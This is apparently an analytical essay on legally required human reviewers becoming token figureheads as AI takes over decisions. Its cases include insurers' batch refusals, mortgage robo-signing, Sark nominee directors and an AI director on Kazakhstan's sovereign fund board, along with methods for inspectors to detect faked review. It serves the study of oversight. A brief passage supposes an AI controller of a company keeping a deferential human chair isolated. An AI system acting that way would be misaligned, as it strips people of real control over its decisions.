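In 1858 the Tokugawa government made the emperor politically important again by asking him to approve an unpopular trade treaty with the United States. Emperor Kōmei refused, and the government signed anyway. Its opponents could now present resistance to the shogun as loyalty to the emperor. The last shogun, Tokugawa Yoshinobu, formally returned his authority to the throne in November 1867, apparently hoping to keep a leading role in the next government. On 3 January 1868 troops from Satsuma, Chōshū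 and other regional lords' domains took control of the palace in Kyoto, and their allies at court announced the restoration of imperial rule.

The new emperor, Meiji, was fifteen. When the two sides fought near Kyoto later that month, his supporters carried an imperial banner that marked the shogun's men as rebels against the throne. One domain closed its castle to the shogun's retreating troops, and another changed sides and fired on them. The shogunate fell, and the emperor's office survived with far more prestige than before. Men from the victorious domains then made most of the important decisions in Meiji's name, though historians disagree about how much he influenced those decisions.

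Something similar happened in Cairo. In 1412 rebels against Sultan Faraj couldn't agree on which of them should replace him, so they made the caliph sultan. One of their leaders took the throne from him about six months later.

A cautious controller therefore has a reason to keep a figurehead isolated as well as powerless. The same would apply to a human chair who defers to a company's AI but still has the legal right to call a shareholders' meeting. She might never do so on her own, but angry investors could persuade her to.

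### What the comparison can't show

| Office | Who paid | Who enforced it or benefited | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel firemen | Railroads | The union, state governments and courts | 48 years after the 1937 agreement | Severance, attrition and repeal |
| Swedish monarch | Taxpayers | Parliament, under the constitution | Since 1975 without formal powers | Still exists |
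| Emperors under the shoguns | Mostly military rulers | Shoguns, then their rivals | 676 years from 1192 | The shogunate's fall, which the office survived |
| Late Merovingian kings | Mayors of the palace | The same mayors | About 64 years, counting from 687 | Church approval for a new dynasty |
| Abbasid caliphs in Cairo | Mamluk sultans | The same sultans | 256 years | Ottoman conquest |

The table is a poor basis for a forecast, although it seems to favour usefulness. Five cases are very few, and they are here because people remember them. A minor court official whom a ruler dropped after a year may have left no trace. To compare the two kinds of retention properly, a historian would need a list of offices that lost their work, including those that disappeared at once. The dates are also partly a matter of choice. The Merovingian kings lost their power gradually, but the figure for them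 starts in 687, when the battle of Tertry made one family of mayors dominant.

The offices differed in cost as well as in what kept them. A state can cheaply support one royal household, but the railroads were paying some 30,000 firemen, so they had a much stronger reason to fight the rule. A fairer test would compare similar jobs with and without legal protection. The offices also don't fit neatly into the categories, since the firemen did some useful work and custom helped to protect the Merovingians.

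The most serious problem with comparing these cases to AI is that the people who held the real power all depended on human followers. A shogun needed warriors, and some of them changed sides when they saw the emperor's banner. Charles Martel's sons needed Frankish nobles to accept their orders. If software and machines could do the fighting and administration, a ruler would have less reason to care whom soldiers and officials considered legitimate.

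The firemen, too, could hold out partly because they shared a union with workers the railroads still needed to run the trains, the conductors and brakemen. In 1985 the railroads faced a possible strike by 67,000 members of that union, the United Transportation Union, over about 5,000 firemen's jobs. If AI could replace the whole crew, a strike would threaten the railroads much less, and the union would have far less power to make them keep unneeded workers.

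## Do the humans whom the law requires still decide?

The people whom the law requires often no longer decide, especially where one person has to approve thousands of decisions. Unlike a fireman on a diesel locomotive, a doctor who reviews an insurer's refusals has authority to decide. But she can lose it in practice if her employer gives her more cases than she can read, even if the law stays the same and she still has the power to overturn a refusal.

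### How a reviewer stops reviewing

Suppose the doctor reviews 20 proposed refusals a day and spends 20 minutes on each. The insurer then buys software that proposes refusals much faster, and her load rises to 400 a day. She works the same hours, so she now has one minute per case, which is enough time to open a patient's file but not to read it.

The number of cases that reach her is partly a design choice. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, points out that oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on the reviewers' competence. The insurer could send her only the 20 most doubtful refusals, but then nobody would look at the other 380. That would break a rule that a human must approve every refusal, and it would rely on the software to identify which of its decisions might be wrong.

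Disagreeing now takes her much more work than agreeing. She can accept a refusal with one click. To reject it, she has to read the file and write down her reasons, which might take 15 minutes, the time she has for 15 other cases. If her manager counts cases per day, reviewing them carefully makes her look slow.

After a few years of this, the insurance reviewer may also be worse at her job. Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared examinations that experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI, before and after the centres began using AI to point out suspicious growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before the change and 22.4% after it. The study didn't randomise patients, so other changes at the centres could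 explain part of the drop. The reviewer may lose more skill than the doctors did, because they were still doing colonoscopies every week and she has more or less stopped reading files.

The person whose signature the law requires may eventually ask a second AI to check the file for errors. This could help a lot if the second system is good and makes different mistakes from the first. If both run on the same model, the second will probably miss some of the same things, and the signature will mean little more than that two programs agreed.

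### What 41 policies took for granted

Lawmakers have mostly assumed that human reviewers would keep reviewing. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 documents from around the world that required or recommended human oversight of government algorithms. He searched for recent legislation, followed up academic and news coverage, and gathered manuals, policies and court cases on American risk assessments in criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty-three of the documents were proposed or enacted laws, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned the risk assessments. He sorted the documents by the main principle each relied on.

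| Approach | Documents | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Some human involvement, or safeguards for people who face a fully automated decision |
| Preserve human discretion | 14 | A person who is free to depart from the algorithm's advice |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | A person who can override the algorithm, understands it and weighs other information |

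Green's first finding was that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. When American judges departed from risk scores, they often did so to detain people whom the algorithm would have released, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explaining the algorithm's reasoning, a popular remedy, could make people trust wrong advice more. In at least one case, though, people did better: child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

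He also found that the policies make bad algorithms easier to adopt. An agency can promote an algorithm as more accurate than its staff and then, when critics object, defend it by saying that the staff will check it. In Detroit, police arrested an innocent Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, making them a "moral crumple zone" (people who take the blame for a system's failure), although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

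Green wanted to replace this with what he called institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and why the chosen algorithm is trustworthy. If the plan includes human reviewers, the agency would need experiments, first with laypeople in a lab and then with practitioners, showing that people can do the reviewing. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan, and the agency would keep monitoring the reviewers afterwards.

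This puts the burden on the people who chose the system, which seems right because they, unlike the reviewer, can fix it. But a written justification can become a formality as easily as a signature can. Green's survey is also limited as evidence, because he picked and coded the documents himself and the research he relied on was largely about older prediction tools, which gave a score or a match and couldn't discuss a case with the reviewer.

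### Do reviewers catch an AI's mistakes?

Newer experiments mostly support Green's first finding, though reviewers don't follow bad advice every time. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose job applicants to interview with help from a simulated AI. Without AI, or with an unbiased one, participants picked white and non-white applicants at equal rates. When the AI favoured one racial group, participants also favoured it up to 90% of the time.

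The researchers compared equally qualified applicants, so each recommendation looked reasonable by itself. This kind of bias shows up only across many decisions, so even a careful person reviewing one case at a time would have trouble seeing it, and a statistician analyzing the decisions together would do better.

Doctors had a fairer chance to catch errors in a trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), who gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had been trained to use AI and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of them, the researchers planted mistakes in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others. If the three cases with planted mistakes account for the whole difference, the doctors scored roughly 62% on them. They evidently rejected some of the bad advice, but not enough for an insurer or hospital to count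 on them to catch the AI's errors.

Reviewers do better when the AI helps them check something they can then look up themselves. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for reviewers of debt cases in which the debtor never responded. In a default judgment, the court rules for the creditor without a contest, so the reviewer may be the only person who checks whether the creditor's papers meet the legal requirements. The assistant, which gave citations with its answers, raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to about 94%, and cut their time by over 25%. Reviewers made 62% fewer errors about the balance at the time the lender wrote off the debt, and 47% fewer about the date of the last payment and whether the claim had expired.

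That result is encouraging for the last step above, in which the reviewer turns to another AI. But the assistant was helping people find faults in a creditor's filings. The study didn't measure how often they would notice faults in the assistant's own answers, which is the job most human-in-the-loop laws give human reviewers.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a weakness that all of this research shares. Studies of oversight are mostly conceptual or controlled tests of artificial tasks, and they are disconnected from what reviewers do at work. Participants in an experiment usually have no monthly target or manager, so experiments could easily make human review look better than it is.

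### Fifty refusals in ten seconds

Many American states require a doctor to review an insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna, one of the country's largest health insurers, met this requirement for some claims with a system called PXDX. Software checked whether the test or treatment was on Cigna's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor for refusal. One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to refuse 50 claims at a time.

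Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or 100 hours in total. One doctor refused 121,000 claims. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many PXDX cases they had cleared.

Cigna's own estimates show why it wanted a doctor's signature rather than a review. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list, which it expected would let it refuse over 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per refusal. Former executives said that an ordinary refusal, reviewed by a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. With real review, most of these refusals would have cost more than they saved, and Cigna would probably have kept paying the claims. The expense of a doctor's time was therefore the patients' main protection. Cigna expected only 5% of them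 to appeal.

The practice became public through internal spreadsheets, former employees and a patient, himself a doctor, who was suspicious of the vague letter refusing to pay for his $350 blood test. By then Cigna had used the system for more than a decade, so the yearly chance of detection, q in the payoff model, must have been low. The company called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and doesn't stop anyone getting care, because it reviews claims after treatment.

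Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that this was still true because doctors operated the system. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed in March 2025. His *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) holds that the plan's wording doesn't let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Drozd also found that the patients had adequately alleged that Cigna had broken a California law under which only a licensed professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary.

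In this early ruling, the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true. He found that three of the six plaintiffs had never had a claim go through PXDX, and he threw out the parts of their case that depended on it. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PXDX is an "algorithm" and denied breaking federal benefits law. By August 2026 the company had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The court had scheduled a trial for November 2027, by which time the patients will have waited more than four years for a verdict.

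### Affidavits that nobody read

Even without AI, people who are required to review documents can end up just signing them. In many American states, a lender needs a court's permission to take a borrower's home, and it supports its case with an affidavit, a sworn statement by someone with personal knowledge of the loan. After house prices collapsed, lenders needed a huge number of these statements, and a few employees signed them in bulk. The Congressional Research Service's *"Robo-Signing" and Other Alleged Documentation Problems* traces this practice at several large mortgage companies.

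Jeffrey Stephan, who headed the document team at Ally Financial (formerly GMAC), was supposed to read each document, check that the foreclosure was justified and sign in front of a notary. He handled 10,000 documents a month, which left him a minute and a half for each, and he admitted signing them without reading them, according to the ABA Journal, a magazine for lawyers. A manager at Bank of America signed 67,908 documents in two years, according to Swanson in *OIG Audit*, which is about 135 every working day.

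Here too, disagreeing put employees at a disadvantage. National Mortgage News' *HUD Audits Detail 'Robo' Behavior on FHA Loans* reports that government auditors found managers at Bank of America and Wells Fargo had pressed staff to work faster without proper review. Credit Slips' *HUD Inspector General fills in some details on robo-signing and other abuses* (2012) adds that the banks judged employees on how many documents they produced, without concern for accuracy.

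Lawyers for homeowners exposed this in 2010 by questioning the signers under oath. Ally halted evictions in 23 states. Its mortgage arm apologised for a "procedural error" but maintained that the facts in the affidavits were correct, according to National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer*. That may well have been true of most affidavits, since most borrowers had presumably stopped paying. But because nobody had read the files, the company had no good way to know which affidavits were wrong. The inspector general's reports describe foreclosures with missing documents, wrong amounts owed and forged signatures (Stein, 2012, *HUD Inspector General's Reports on Foreclosure Handling Process*).

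In 2012 five large banks agreed to a $25 billion settlement that, among other things, barred them from paying staff by volume in ways that encouraged haste over care. This was a sensible addition. Signers were already required to know what they were swearing to, but that rule had failed because the banks rewarded them for signing without checking.

### The directors of Sark

Sark is a Channel Island with about 600 inhabitants and no income tax. In the 1990s many of them were directors of companies they knew almost nothing about. Company law required each company to have a director, and tax authorities often treat a company as resident wherever its directors manage it. An owner in London or Dublin could therefore pay an islander to be a nominee director, who signed whatever the owner sent, and then claim that the company was managed on Sark.

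The trade, known as the Sark Lark, was hardly a secret, since the directors' names were on public registers. Andrew Edwards, a former British Treasury official, reported in a 1998 review for the Home Office that the islanders held an estimated 15,000 directorships, and that three of them appeared to hold between 1,600 and 3,000 each. A director of 3,000 companies who works 2,000 hours a year has 40 minutes a year for each company.

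In *Official Receiver v Vass*, an English court disqualified a Sark resident who had been a director of more than a thousand companies. Guernsey, which regulates finance on Sark, passed a law in 2000 that required professional directors to get a licence unless they held six or fewer directorships. Much of the business then moved elsewhere. In 2012 The Guardian and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists identified 28 nominee directors, some working from as far away as Nevis and Dubai, who together fronted more than 21,500 companies.

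Sark differs from the other two cases because the owners hired islanders as directors and nobody ever expected them to decide anything. The doctors and the mortgage staff had a real job, but they had too many cases to do it properly. A legal limit on caseload could have helped the doctors, whereas a cap of six companies per director on Sark would mainly have meant hiring more islanders.

### When does a human's involvement count?

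Judges and regulators in Europe have started to look at how much influence the human actually has. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on credit scores that lenders rely on heavily. The case began after a lender turned down a German applicant with a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and that the lender made the decision, but the German court found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case.

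The judges worried that if only the lender counted as the decision-maker, the applicant could demand an explanation from a lender that didn't know how the score worked, while the agency that did know would have no duty to give one. Their ruling closes this gap by treating a human who nearly always follows a score as adding little. The ruling doesn't set a percentage, so a lender that departs from the score in one case out of ten could argue that it is using its own judgment.

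Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, sets out five criteria for human involvement in its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The person should review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome, be able to influence it, have the authority to change it, have suitable training, and take account of the relevant data. They should review every decision before it takes effect. Spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The organisation should also keep a record of what the human did.

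The doctors who refused claims in batches would fail this test, but it is less clear who would pass. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as late too often, and a manager issues a warning "following a review of that data". The ICO counts this as meaningful, even though the manager could have just glanced at the same list of late arrivals for ten seconds. SB 947 similarly allows a reviewer in California to corroborate a decision from the software's own data.

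British companies have had less reason to fake a human review since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which usually lets them admit that software decides. *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026), a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) describing the new law as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". But those safeguards cost money, and a company avoids them if it can say that a human was meaningfully involved.

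Many organisations seem to say that humans still decide. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), which assesses the draft guidance's likely effects, cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs and only 2% reported no oversight. It adds that many organisations call their systems "decision support", which keeps them outside the rules. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO talked to 30 employers about recruitment and concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions. These findings cover different groups, but the contrast is a good reason not to trust organisations' reports of their own oversight.

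### What can an inspector see?

An inspector can show that a review didn't happen much more easily than they can show that it did. Nobody can assess a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, so a log of review times was enough to embarrass Cigna. But if regulators required at least five minutes per claim, a reviewer could leave the file open for that long without reading it.

Counting how often reviewers disagree with the software seems more promising. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes a similar suggestion from the ICO, that organisations flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI and can't show that they really assessed its outputs. Green objects that a target for overrides makes little sense, because an agency should fix or drop an algorithm so bad that people must often overrule it.

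The override rate is also easy to fake. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions and gets 200 of them wrong. One reviewer checks each case carefully, while another rejects one in fifty at random because they have heard that the regulator dislikes reviewers who always agree. Both could have an override rate of about 2%.

| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions overridden | 200 | 200 |
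| AI's errors corrected (out of 200) | 160 | 4 |
| Correct decisions overturned | 40 | 196 |
| Planted errors caught (out of 100) | About 80 | About 2 |

The first row is what an organisation's records usually show, and it is identical for both. The last row is enough to tell them apart. An inspector could obtain it by secretly adding 100 cases with known errors to the reviewers' normal work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on such cases, which could also be used to test them. The test would work only if the company couldn't warn its staff. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, but this would still test the review itself rather than the paperwork.

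Inspectors can also examine the conditions reviewers work under. The same book lists authority among the things a real overseer needs, meaning that overriding the system "carries no career cost under a throughput metric". Cigna's scorecards and the banks' staff evaluations would reveal any such penalty. A regulator would probably learn more from one month's performance targets than from ten thousand signed reviews.

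None of this helps much with a company director, who makes only a few large decisions a year. An inspector can't plant a hundred errors in so few decisions, and any single vote for the AI's recommendation can be sensible. The inspector would have to read the minutes and question the director, which is slow and depends on the inspector's own judgment.

### Is a token human better than nobody?

Token roles are reasonable to defend because even a human who decides nothing gives the people affected a name, which can be useful. Homeowners' lawyers could question Jeffrey Stephan under oath because he had signed the affidavits. The patient who challenged his $350 bill had a letter signed by a doctor, and reporters could look that doctor up in Cigna's spreadsheet. If software had issued the affidavits and the letter without a human signature, the lawyers and reporters could still have demanded records,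 but they would have had to know which records to ask for. They can ask an employee an open question, and an angry employee may answer it.

A legally required role that has become a formality can also regain its power. It is easier to tell existing reviewers to start reading than to persuade a legislature to create reviewers after an industry has learned to do without them. Somewhat similarly, the shogun's enemies in Japan were able to use the emperor's office after centuries of neglect.

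How easily a legislature could restore authority to the people the law requires depends on whether there are enough of them and whether they still have the skill to decide. If Cigna's doctors had spent ten minutes on each of the 300,000 claims, they would have needed 50,000 hours instead of 100, or about 150 doctors working full time for the two months. An insurer can't hire that many doctors quickly. If the people in these roles have also lost their skill, as may have begun to happen in the Polish clinics, the legislature would be restoring authority to people who may use it badly.

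A token human also does some harm in the meantime. Patients who see a doctor's signature may assume that a doctor looked at their case and not bother to appeal, and in the court experiments even minimal human scrutiny made an algorithm's decision seem fair. If no human held the role, people could at least see that. This harm probably outweighs the benefit where decisions are small and numerous, because few patients will ever sue over a few hundred dollars or learn that they have grounds to.

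When the law requires a named person so that there is somebody to sue, it matters whether that person leads to whoever is in control. Stephan was an ordinary employee, and his testimony led to his employer, which had the money and could change its practices. The Sark directors did not lead to the owners, because they often had little to tell and had been hired partly to keep the owners' names off the register. If a court disqualified one director, the owner could find another.

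## What happens when the enforcers rely on AI?

Enforcers that rely on AI could become much better at catching companies that fake human review, but they may have less reason to catch them. An insurance inspector who used to read fifty files a year could have software read every file. But a government that lets AI draft its rules may find it harder to see why an insurer needs a doctor. In the few cases so far, enforcers that use AI have mostly kept some people involved. Kazakhstan's government, however, gave an AI system a board seat that the country's company law reserves for humans.

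### Who guards the guardians?

Leonid Hurwicz shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for work on mechanism design, the study of how to write rules that lead self-interested people to a desired result. His Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, is about enforcement. A penalty deters people only if somebody imposes it, and that person has interests too. The title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who mocked husbands for hiring guards to keep their wives faithful, since a clever wife would seduce the guards first. Hiring a second guard to watch the first repeats the problem. Hurwicz thought the chain could end with people who enforce a rule because they believe in it.

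Georgia's rule that a licensed provider must approve refusals made by an insurer's AI depends on a chain like this. The insurer would save money by skipping the review, so a regulator has to threaten it with penalties. Legislators decide how much money the regulator gets, and voters can remove the legislators. AI could change what any of these people do, in four main ways.

| What AI changes | How it could protect the required human | How it could weaken the requirement |
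|---|---|---|
| Detecting breaches | Software reads every file | Companies use AI to produce convincing fake reviews |
| Reading and writing the rule | Drafters find loopholes before the rule takes effect | Officials approve careless wording or a convenient interpretation |
| The will to insist on a human | Officials see AI's mistakes in their own work | Officials trust AI and see the human as a waste of money |
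| Dependence on regulated firms | Officials learn enough about AI to question what companies tell them | The agency can't work without a supplier it is supposed to regulate |

Only the first of these directly changes the payoff model's p (the chance that an empty seat is caught) and q (the chance that a token role is caught). The other three affect whether anyone acts on a breach, which matters because companies have no reason to change if a regulator finds every token reviewer but fines nobody.

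### Reading every file

Inspectors have always had to work from samples. Suppose an insurer refuses 10,000 claims and its doctors sign 100 of the refusals without reading them. An inspector who reads 50 of the files at random has only about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the 100.

Now suppose the inspector has software that reads all 10,000 files. It correctly flags 95 of the 100 bad reviews and wrongly flags 297 (3%) of the good ones. Most of the flags are wrong, but if the inspector reads 50 flagged files, about 12 will be bad. A random sample of 50 each year would turn up one bad file every two years on average. The inspector works the same hours and still makes every decision, but catches about 24 times as many bad reviews.

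Using AI for enforcement could solve a serious problem for mandates. In the payoff model, giving humans real authority became more expensive as AI improved, until the regulator had to catch 71% of token roles to make companies obey. An ordinary inspectorate could not read enough files to do that, but AI might. Better AI would then increase both companies' incentive to cheat and their chance of getting caught.

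Some of the gain doesn't need modern AI. A regulator with Cigna's logs would have found its batch refusals in the first month by running a simple query of review times. Regulators lacked access to those records, but legislators can grant it. Newer AI can also compare a reviewer's reasons with the patient's file, or detect that a doctor gave the same reason to 4,000 people.

But companies can use AI too. An insurer could have software write a different, sensible reason for each refusal and keep each file open for a plausible six minutes. The inspector would then have to test the reviewers, for example by planting cases with known errors, which AI can easily invent. But if the insurer has a second AI system check every refusal, that system may catch the planted errors while the doctor keeps signing refusals without reviewing them. The test would show that the files had been checked, but not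 whether a human had checked them. As AI improves, inspectors will increasingly have to question the doctors themselves to find out whether a human made the decision.

The inspector didn't read 342 of the flagged files. The agency could hire more inspectors, ignore the remaining flags, or let the software issue penalties by itself. The last option is cheapest and puts the inspector in much the same position as the insurer's doctor. Michigan's unemployment agency tried something similar with MIDAS, a system whose unreviewed fraud accusations were wrong 93% of the time. Today's AI is much better, but a company facing an automated fine would have good reason to ask for a human, and the agency would have none to offer, even though it wanted the insurer to use humans.

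### Twenty words in a regulation

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation, which regulates aircraft, cars, railways and pipelines, planned to draft its rules with Google's AI model Gemini. A presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. The department wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and its top lawyer said rules only had to be "good enough". It had already used AI on a Federal Aviation Administration rule that was not yet published.

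The rewording of California's SB 947 showed that a few words can determine whether a rule really requires a human. A hurried official who asks an AI for a human-review clause may get one that reads well, and may not notice that it requires almost nothing.

A careful official could write a better rule with the same software by asking it for twenty ways an employer might comply without the human deciding anything, then closing those loopholes one at a time. This would probably have caught the leftover phrase in SB 947 that may exclude firings from its burden-of-proof clause. The effect of AI on drafting therefore depends heavily on what officials want from it, and officials who want a draft that is only "good enough" seem unlikely to spend the time they save on loopholes.

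Federal agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, take public comments and explain the final version before it takes effect. A court can strike the rule down if the reasoning is bad. These steps protect human-review clauses only if someone reads closely at each stage, but a company can use AI to write comments and the agency can use AI to summarise them.

AI can also help officials find rules to remove. Ohio has used it to search the state's laws and regulations for requirements that people do something in person, so that they could be repealed. Many of these requirements probably should be repealed, such as those that make people hand over a form they could have emailed. But requiring people to come in person often also preserves the job of the human who serves them.

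Old rules that require a human have lasted partly because repealing them takes effort. A legislator has to know that a rule exists, care about it and find time for a bill. If software can list every such rule, legislators can repeal hundreds of them in one vote. The vote is still public, but the people who depend on any single rule have less chance of getting attention for it. Legislators could also use the same search to list decisions that no rule yet requires a human to make.

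### A director who isn't a person

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, has $96 billion in assets (Kemelova, 2026, *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*). In September 2025 the government, its only shareholder, elected an AI system called SKAI to the fund's board, although under the country's law on joint-stock companies a director "may only be a natural person". Ospanov (2025) notes in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, a legal analysis for investors, that the fund told the stock exchange SKAI was an independent director.

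SKAI analyses regulations, internal documents and the board's decisions since 2008, as Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) explains. It runs on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, a company in the fund's own portfolio. A human who had learned the job entirely from the fund's papers and worked in an office supplied by one of its companies would seem a strange choice for an independent director. SKAI can nevertheless vote on strategy, finance and governance, according to Marabai, in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*

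SKAI attended its first meeting in October 2025 and reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75% in a year, to 721 billion tenge, according to *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025). The same account shows that the number of these producers fell from 516 to 497. An independent director might have asked why so much more money was going to slightly fewer suppliers. The account says board members asked how efficiently the fund was carrying out its projects, but the only contribution it attributes to SKAI is the favorable report on purchases.

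When the Kazakhstan Association of Minority Shareholders raised the appointment with the fund, the fund replied in writing, citing a special law that governs it. Under that law, the board consists of a chairperson and members "elected by the Fund's sole shareholder". Ospanov points out that this specifies who elects the directors but not who is eligible. The special law has no eligibility rules of its own, and it keeps the general company law in force unless it provides otherwise. On the fund's reading, the government could apparently also elect another company as a director, which Kazakhstan's general company law doesn't allow.

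Ospanov's reading seems clearly better, but it is hard to see who would take the matter to court. Under the company law, a director can challenge a board decision that broke the rules if they missed the meeting or voted against the decision. A shareholder can challenge a decision that harms the company's or the shareholder's interests. The fund's only shareholder is the government, which elected SKAI and elects the other directors too. The association can complain, but it owns no shares in the fund. Hurwicz's chain of guards is very short here, because the same government made the rule, broke it and holds most of the power to object.

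People who accept SKAI's appointment still have to work out how it can do the job. Directors can't delegate their functions, but a human has to upload SKAI's documents, set it up for meetings and perhaps sign its ballot when the board votes by post. Ospanov suggests that a court could treat this help as delegation.

It's also unclear whether SKAI counts towards a quorum, the minimum number of directors who must take part. Suppose the quorum is half the board. If SKAI is legally a member, the board has eight members, and SKAI's vote plus three human votes would be enough. If it isn't, the board has seven members and three votes are too few, so the decision is invalid. The decision might be a large bond issue, and Ospanov advises investors to get a written promise of compensation in case a court cancels one. Lenders who demanded such promises, or higher interest, might enforce the natural-person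 rule better than any court in this case.

The government could have avoided all of this by making SKAI a board observer, as International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi investment group, did with its own AI system. That system follows discussions and offers analysis but is not a director. Samruk-Kazyna could have had the same help lawfully, so SKAI's vote seems to have added mainly publicity and legal risk. Fergana News asked at the time whether the appointment was a publicity stunt. If it was, SKAI is itself close to a figurehead, and humans do the work that lets software hold the office.

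SKAI had apparently kept its seat as of late 2026. In December 2025, after the government elected another human director, the stock exchange notice *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors* (KASE, 2025) put the board at "eight people", which seems to include SKAI. In 2026, the *Board of Directors* page on Samruk-Kazyna's website listed seven humans and SKAI. It described four of the humans as independent directors but SKAI only as a member, which might be a quiet response to the legal criticism or just loose wording. In September 2026, *Inside Kazakhstan's push to become a regional AI centre* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article, still described SKAI as having voting rights.

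On 11 November, anti-corruption officers detained the fund's chief executive on suspicion of corruption, according to 365info.kz's *КНБ официально заявил о задержании руководителей АО «Самрук-Қазына» и АО «НК «КТЖ»* (2026). The reports do not connect the case with SKAI. On 1 December the government appointed a successor. At a meeting the same day, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev criticised ineffective boards and gave officials a month to prepare a reform package. None of the orders that Kemelova lists concerns SKAI.

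Tokayev's complaints suggest that enforcement at the fund was weak long before it had an AI director. The fund wrote its own procurement rules, made the purchases and checked its own compliance. Tokayev recalled in Ақ Жайық's *«Встал не на те рельсы и поехал в обратную сторону»* that about 15 years ago its managers had persuaded legislators to ban members of parliament from asking about its work. SKAI therefore suggests that a rule reserving a role for humans gives little protection when the government owns the company and likes the idea of an AI director. It is only weak evidence that using AI destroys a government's will to enforce such rules. No competitor forced Samruk-Kazyna to appoint SKAI, and there is little sign that SKAI did the job better than a person.

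### Enforcers with suppliers

Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme for older people, began a programme called WISeR in six states in January 2026. Private technology companies use AI to help judge whether certain treatments, such as some nerve stimulators and knee operations, meet Medicare's conditions before it pays for them. A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse payment. Medicare pays the companies a share of what they save it, adjusted for quality.

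The government requires a human clinician but pays the clinician's employer more when treatments don't go ahead. Suppose a refused operation saves Medicare $10,000 and the company gets 10%. The company earns $1,000 if its clinician agrees with the software's refusal and nothing if she overrules it. Even if she is honest, her employer has a reason to give her more cases and less time, as Cigna did.

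An outside regulator would normally watch for clinicians who sign too quickly. Here Medicare should do that, but it also saves money when they sign too quickly, far more than the company does. Medicare has reasons to be careful, since patients can appeal and older Americans vote in large numbers. It can also audit the companies and reduce their payments. But it would be easier to trust the clinicians' independence if their employer earned the same amount whatever they decided.

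The Transportation Department's reliance on Gemini creates a different conflict. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also owns Waymo, whose driverless taxis the department regulates for safety. There's no sign that Google has tilted Gemini's drafts in Waymo's favour, and doing so would be a huge risk for a small gain. A more ordinary problem is that the department could become unable to manage without Google. If Gemini replaces half its rule-writers, an official who wants to be tough on Alphabet has to think about what happens if the contract ends.

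The same could happen with rules about human control. Suppose a regulator wants an AI company to suspend a model until people have reviewed its decisions, but the regulator's own inspectors use that model every day. Suspending it would stop the inspections too, so the regulator would be tempted to grant an exception, perhaps with good intentions. An agency can reduce this risk by using several suppliers and keeping enough staff to work without AI for a while, but a budget office would want to cut those extra staff.

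### An author on video

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, will let both authors and reviewers use AI for its 2027 edition, but each paper needs a video in which a human author explains the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. A good paper used to be decent evidence that its authors understood the subject, and the committee now wants separate evidence.

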